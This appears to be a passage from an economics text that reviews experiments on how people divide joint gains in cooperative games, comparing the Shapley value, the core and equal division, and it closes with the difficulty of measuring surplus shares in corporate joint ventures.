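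The deciders mostly followed Shapley's axioms, including additivity. The two games in which the pairs earn 40, 40 and 0 differ only in that the second has an extra 30 that requires all three recipients. If additivity holds and that 30 is split equally, each recipient should get 10 more in the second game. The actual increases were 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8. But the deciders clearly rejected the null player axiom, since they gave $11.34 to a recipient who added nothing to any group.

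In several of the games, the core contains only one division, and the Shapley value is exactly halfway between that division and the equal split. In the last game in the table, for example, the core division is 50, 30 and 10. In these games, a weight of 0.37 on the Shapley value therefore gives the same result as a weight of 0.18 on the core division. The game with the null player helps separate these explanations, because a weight of 0.18 on any core division would give that player about $16.30, while a weight of 0.37 on the Shapley value would give about $12.60, which is much closer to the actual average.

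In the quiz version, the deciders didn't know how hard the quiz was or how the answers affected what each group could earn. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that many may have treated the quiz results as random. The nearly identical results of the quiz and random versions are therefore weak evidence that people don't care whether the recipients earned their positions. The musicians' results show that the weight on contribution depends on the setting, so 0.37 isn't a general measure of people's sense of fairness.

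Nobody in these games earns anything alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people want to divide the whole equally or only the surplus. The difference is large for A and C. If the Shapley value has a weight of 0.37 and equal division of the 240 has the rest, A, B and C would get about 98.5, 83 and 58.5. If equal surplus division has the rest instead, they would get about 117.4, 83 and 39.6.

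The first of these divisions gives C almost as much as the share rule does, although it doesn't depend on C's power. Someone who saw only C's payment couldn't tell whether C had bargained hard or its partners disliked inequality.

### Free bargaining among three

In 1954, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering began the experimental study of bargaining in larger groups. They told people what each coalition could earn and let them talk. Personalities and even the seating around the table affected the agreements, though none of the rules takes either into account. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) review this and later experiments in *An experiment on the Nash program*.

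Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth studied bargaining between a monopolist and two weaker players in 1977, varying what the players knew and could say. The average results were close to the Shapley value, but players also clearly tended to split equally. In a similar market with one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between an equal split and the core division, in which the monopolist takes everything. An average close to the Shapley value could therefore come from a mixture of these two kinds of agreement, even if no group divided the gains according to each player's average contribution.

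Bargaining power also depends on who can talk to whom. Gary Bolton, Kalyan Chatterjee and Kathleen McGinn found in 2003 that players with weak alternatives do better when communication is restricted, especially if messages have to pass through them. Public offers help players with strong alternatives, because the others then bid against each other. The coalition values and the share rule's payoffs would not reflect this source of power unless an analyst included it in the weights.

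Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, let subjects at Waseda University propose any coalition and division at any time, but an agreement needed the consent of everyone in that coalition. In one game, players 1 and 2 could earn 90 together, players 1 and 3 could earn 70, players 2 and 3 could earn 50, and all three could earn 120.

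Groups were much more likely to reach full agreement when the core was not empty, and their divisions were often in it. Most of the other divisions were in the equal division core, a larger set that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. A division is in this set if no coalition could make all its members better off by splitting its own earnings equally. For example, a division of 50, 35 and 35 is in the equal division core but not in the core. Players 1 and 2 could both gain by dividing their 90 as, say, 52 and 38, but an equal split would leave player 1 with only 45.

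When a division fell outside even the equal division core, it was usually because players had ignored the weakest pair. With payoffs of 80, 20 and 20, for example, players 2 and 3 could leave and get 25 each. People may overlook such a pair because they concentrate on the more valuable coalitions.

In this game, the Shapley value of 50, 40 and 30 is in both sets, but an equal split of 40 each is in neither. An agreement in the core is therefore evidence against equal division, but not evidence for the core over the Shapley value.

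The share rule's division of 120, 60 and 60 among A, B and C is also in the equal division core, although it isn't in the core. If A and B split their 186 equally, each would get 93, and A would lose 27. Partners who considered only equal splits would therefore not object to the share rule's division. A and B could both gain without C, but they would have to consider an unequal split, such as 124 and 62, to see this.

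*The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues, 2012) describes a very different procedure. Three players elect one of themselves as the agent, who then divides the money without needing anyone's consent. The same three people repeat this 40 times. Shinoda and Funaki note that the method got all three to cooperate.

According to de Clippel and Rozen, the agents always either favoured themselves or split the money equally, so the division varied widely with who was chosen. When the agent wasn't the strongest player, neither choice matched any of the standard cooperative solutions. Players also tended to answer aggressive demands with aggressive demands. An agent who split equally might therefore have been fair-minded or might have feared retaliation in later rounds, and we can't tell which from the payments alone.

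### Procedures meant to produce the Shapley value

In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a randomly chosen proposer may have to leave if the proposal is refused. This should give each player the Shapley value on average. David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein added an auction for the right to propose. Each player offers payments to the others, and the player with the highest net bid pays what they offered and makes the proposal. The bids should cancel out the advantage of proposing, so that players get the Shapley value every time, not only on average.

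Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure*, compared choosing the proposer at random with choosing one by bidding, in an experiment with 164 students at Osaka University. The students played four games twice each in groups of four, and changed groups and roles between rounds. A rejected proposer always had to leave. All four players reached agreement in 97 of 168 rounds with a random proposer and in 67 of 160 with bidding, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in any single game.

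The table compares two of the games, using only the groups that reached full agreement.

| Total | Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Stand-alone values | 0 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| 200 | Equal division | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | Equal surplus division | 27.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| 200 | Shapley value | 22.1 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 71.3 |
| 200 | Average with random proposer | 45.9 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 53.1 |
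| 200 | Average with bidding | 50.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| 100 | Stand-alone values | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | Equal division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | Equal surplus division | 7.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | Shapley value | 0 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 40.8 |
| 100 | Average with random proposer | 11.1 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 35.1 |
| 100 | Average with bidding | 22.2 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 28.8 |

Neither procedure produced the Shapley value. In the game worth 200, the students divided the whole almost equally under both procedures, even though the Shapley value gives player 4 more than three times as much as player 1. The players' stand-alone values differ in these games, unlike in the games that de Clippel and Rozen used, so dividing the whole equally gives a different result from dividing the surplus equally.

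In the game worth 100, an equal split was harder to sustain. It would have given player 4 only 25, less than the 30 that player could earn alone, and the other three players could earn the full 100 without player 1. When the proposer was chosen at random, average payoffs were closest to equal surplus division, which is also Nash's symmetric solution. People may therefore prefer equal division until someone has a clear reason to refuse it. But with bidding, player 1 got 22.2 despite being a null player, one who adds nothing to the joint gains.

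The auction made the results less reliable, although it was meant to make them more so. Player 4 won the right to propose 62 times and player 1 only 21 times, although in theory all four players should be equally likely to win. Proposers who had won an auction offered themselves about 38% more than their Shapley value on average, compared with about 19% for randomly chosen proposers, and proposals were more likely to fail when proposers kept more for themselves. In the game worth 200, groups earned 75% of the possible total with the auction and 86% without it.

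Chessa and colleagues suggest that the auction winners may have felt entitled to a larger share, or that the people keenest to exploit the proposer role may have bid the most for it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the auction both selects the proposers and gives them a reason to feel they earned the role.

Chessa and colleagues also compared random proposers with a procedure that Eyal Winter devised in 1994, in which players take turns announcing how much they want for joining a coalition. A coalition forms once it can meet its members' demands. Groups reached full agreement more often and earned more when one player proposed a complete division. When all four players agreed, average payoffs were closer to the Shapley value under Winter's procedure. This is only limited support for his procedure, because groups that reach agreement under a difficult procedure may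 not be typical.

Winter's procedure can also give players a second chance to agree, at a cost. This should reduce the advantage of going first, but in *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2021) found similar results with one round and with two, whether the cost of the second round was low or high. The players seem to have been less sensitive to the rules than the theory assumes.

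A more basic problem is that these procedures are fair only before anyone knows who will go first. Suppose three players can earn 10, 20 and 20 alone, the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 can earn 50, 50 and 60, and all three can earn 100. The Shapley value is about 26.7, 36.7 and 36.7. If player 1 goes first in Winter's procedure, followed by players 2 and 3, the predicted payoffs are 40, 40 and 20. Player 3 gains nothing from cooperating and has little reason to accept 20 when the average over all possible orders is about 36.7.

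Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental Nash program*, therefore let people revise their offers or demands during the negotiation. Full agreement became more common, and groups earned more than under the stricter procedures. It no longer made much difference whether people made offers or demands. When players could also chat, they more often divided the money equally.

Chat doesn't change what any coalition can earn, so neither the Shapley value nor the core can explain this last result. Talking may make people more considerate, or it may help them settle on an obvious division. Either way, partners who know each other and can talk freely may end up closer to equal division than we would predict from the coalition values alone.

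### Joint ventures

Ownership stakes are the most visible evidence of how firms divide joint gains, but neither the stakes nor a venture's reported profits show how the partners divided the surplus. Samsung and Sony's almost equal stakes in S-LCD, for example, look like equal sharing, while construction partners usually divide profits in proportion to investment.

Suppose two firms each own half of a venture that earns 100, so each receives 50. The first also sells parts to the venture, making a profit of 30 that it couldn't have made elsewhere. The second gave up a business worth 40 to join. Their gains are then 80 and 10, so the first firm gets 89% of the surplus even though they own equal shares. An outsider would need to know the price of the parts and the value of the abandoned business to calculate this.

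The same difficulty arises when firms divide profits in proportion to investment. Part of each firm's payment is the ordinary return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, and only the rest is surplus. A 60–40 division of profits might reflect bargaining power, or it might just compensate the firms for supplying 60% and 40% of the capital.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using stock prices. They estimate how much each partner's market value rises when the firms announce a venture, after allowing for movements in the wider market. If a firm worth $50 billion gains 0.2% and its partner worth $2 billion gains 3%, their values rise by $100 million and $60 million. The larger firm gets 62.5% of the combined gain despite its smaller percentage rise. In principle, these figures also include side payments, if investors know about them or can guess their size.

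Gulati and Wang (2003), in *Size of the Pie and Share of the Pie*, used stock-market reactions to study joint ventures that the largest US firms announced between 1987 and 1996. The total gain depended on the partners' existing networks of relationships and on whether the venture was closer to one partner's business than to the other's, but neither factor affected how the partners divided the gain.

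These results give no support for scoring bargaining power by a difference in closeness, which might matter if, for instance, one firm needed the venture more. They don't rule out an effect, though, because share prices also respond to unrelated news, which makes the division hard to measure. This problem is worst when the total gain is small. If one firm gains $60 million and the other loses $50 million, the total is $10 million and the first firm's share is 600%.

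Stock price changes also measure a partner's gain against what investors expected before the announcement, rather than against its stand-alone value. If investors already expected the venture, the price may hardly move, even if the surplus is large. If they feared that a competitor would sign up the partner instead, part of the rise reflects avoiding that loss. Estimating a bargaining weight from stock price gains would therefore require knowing what investors thought each firm would do without the deal.
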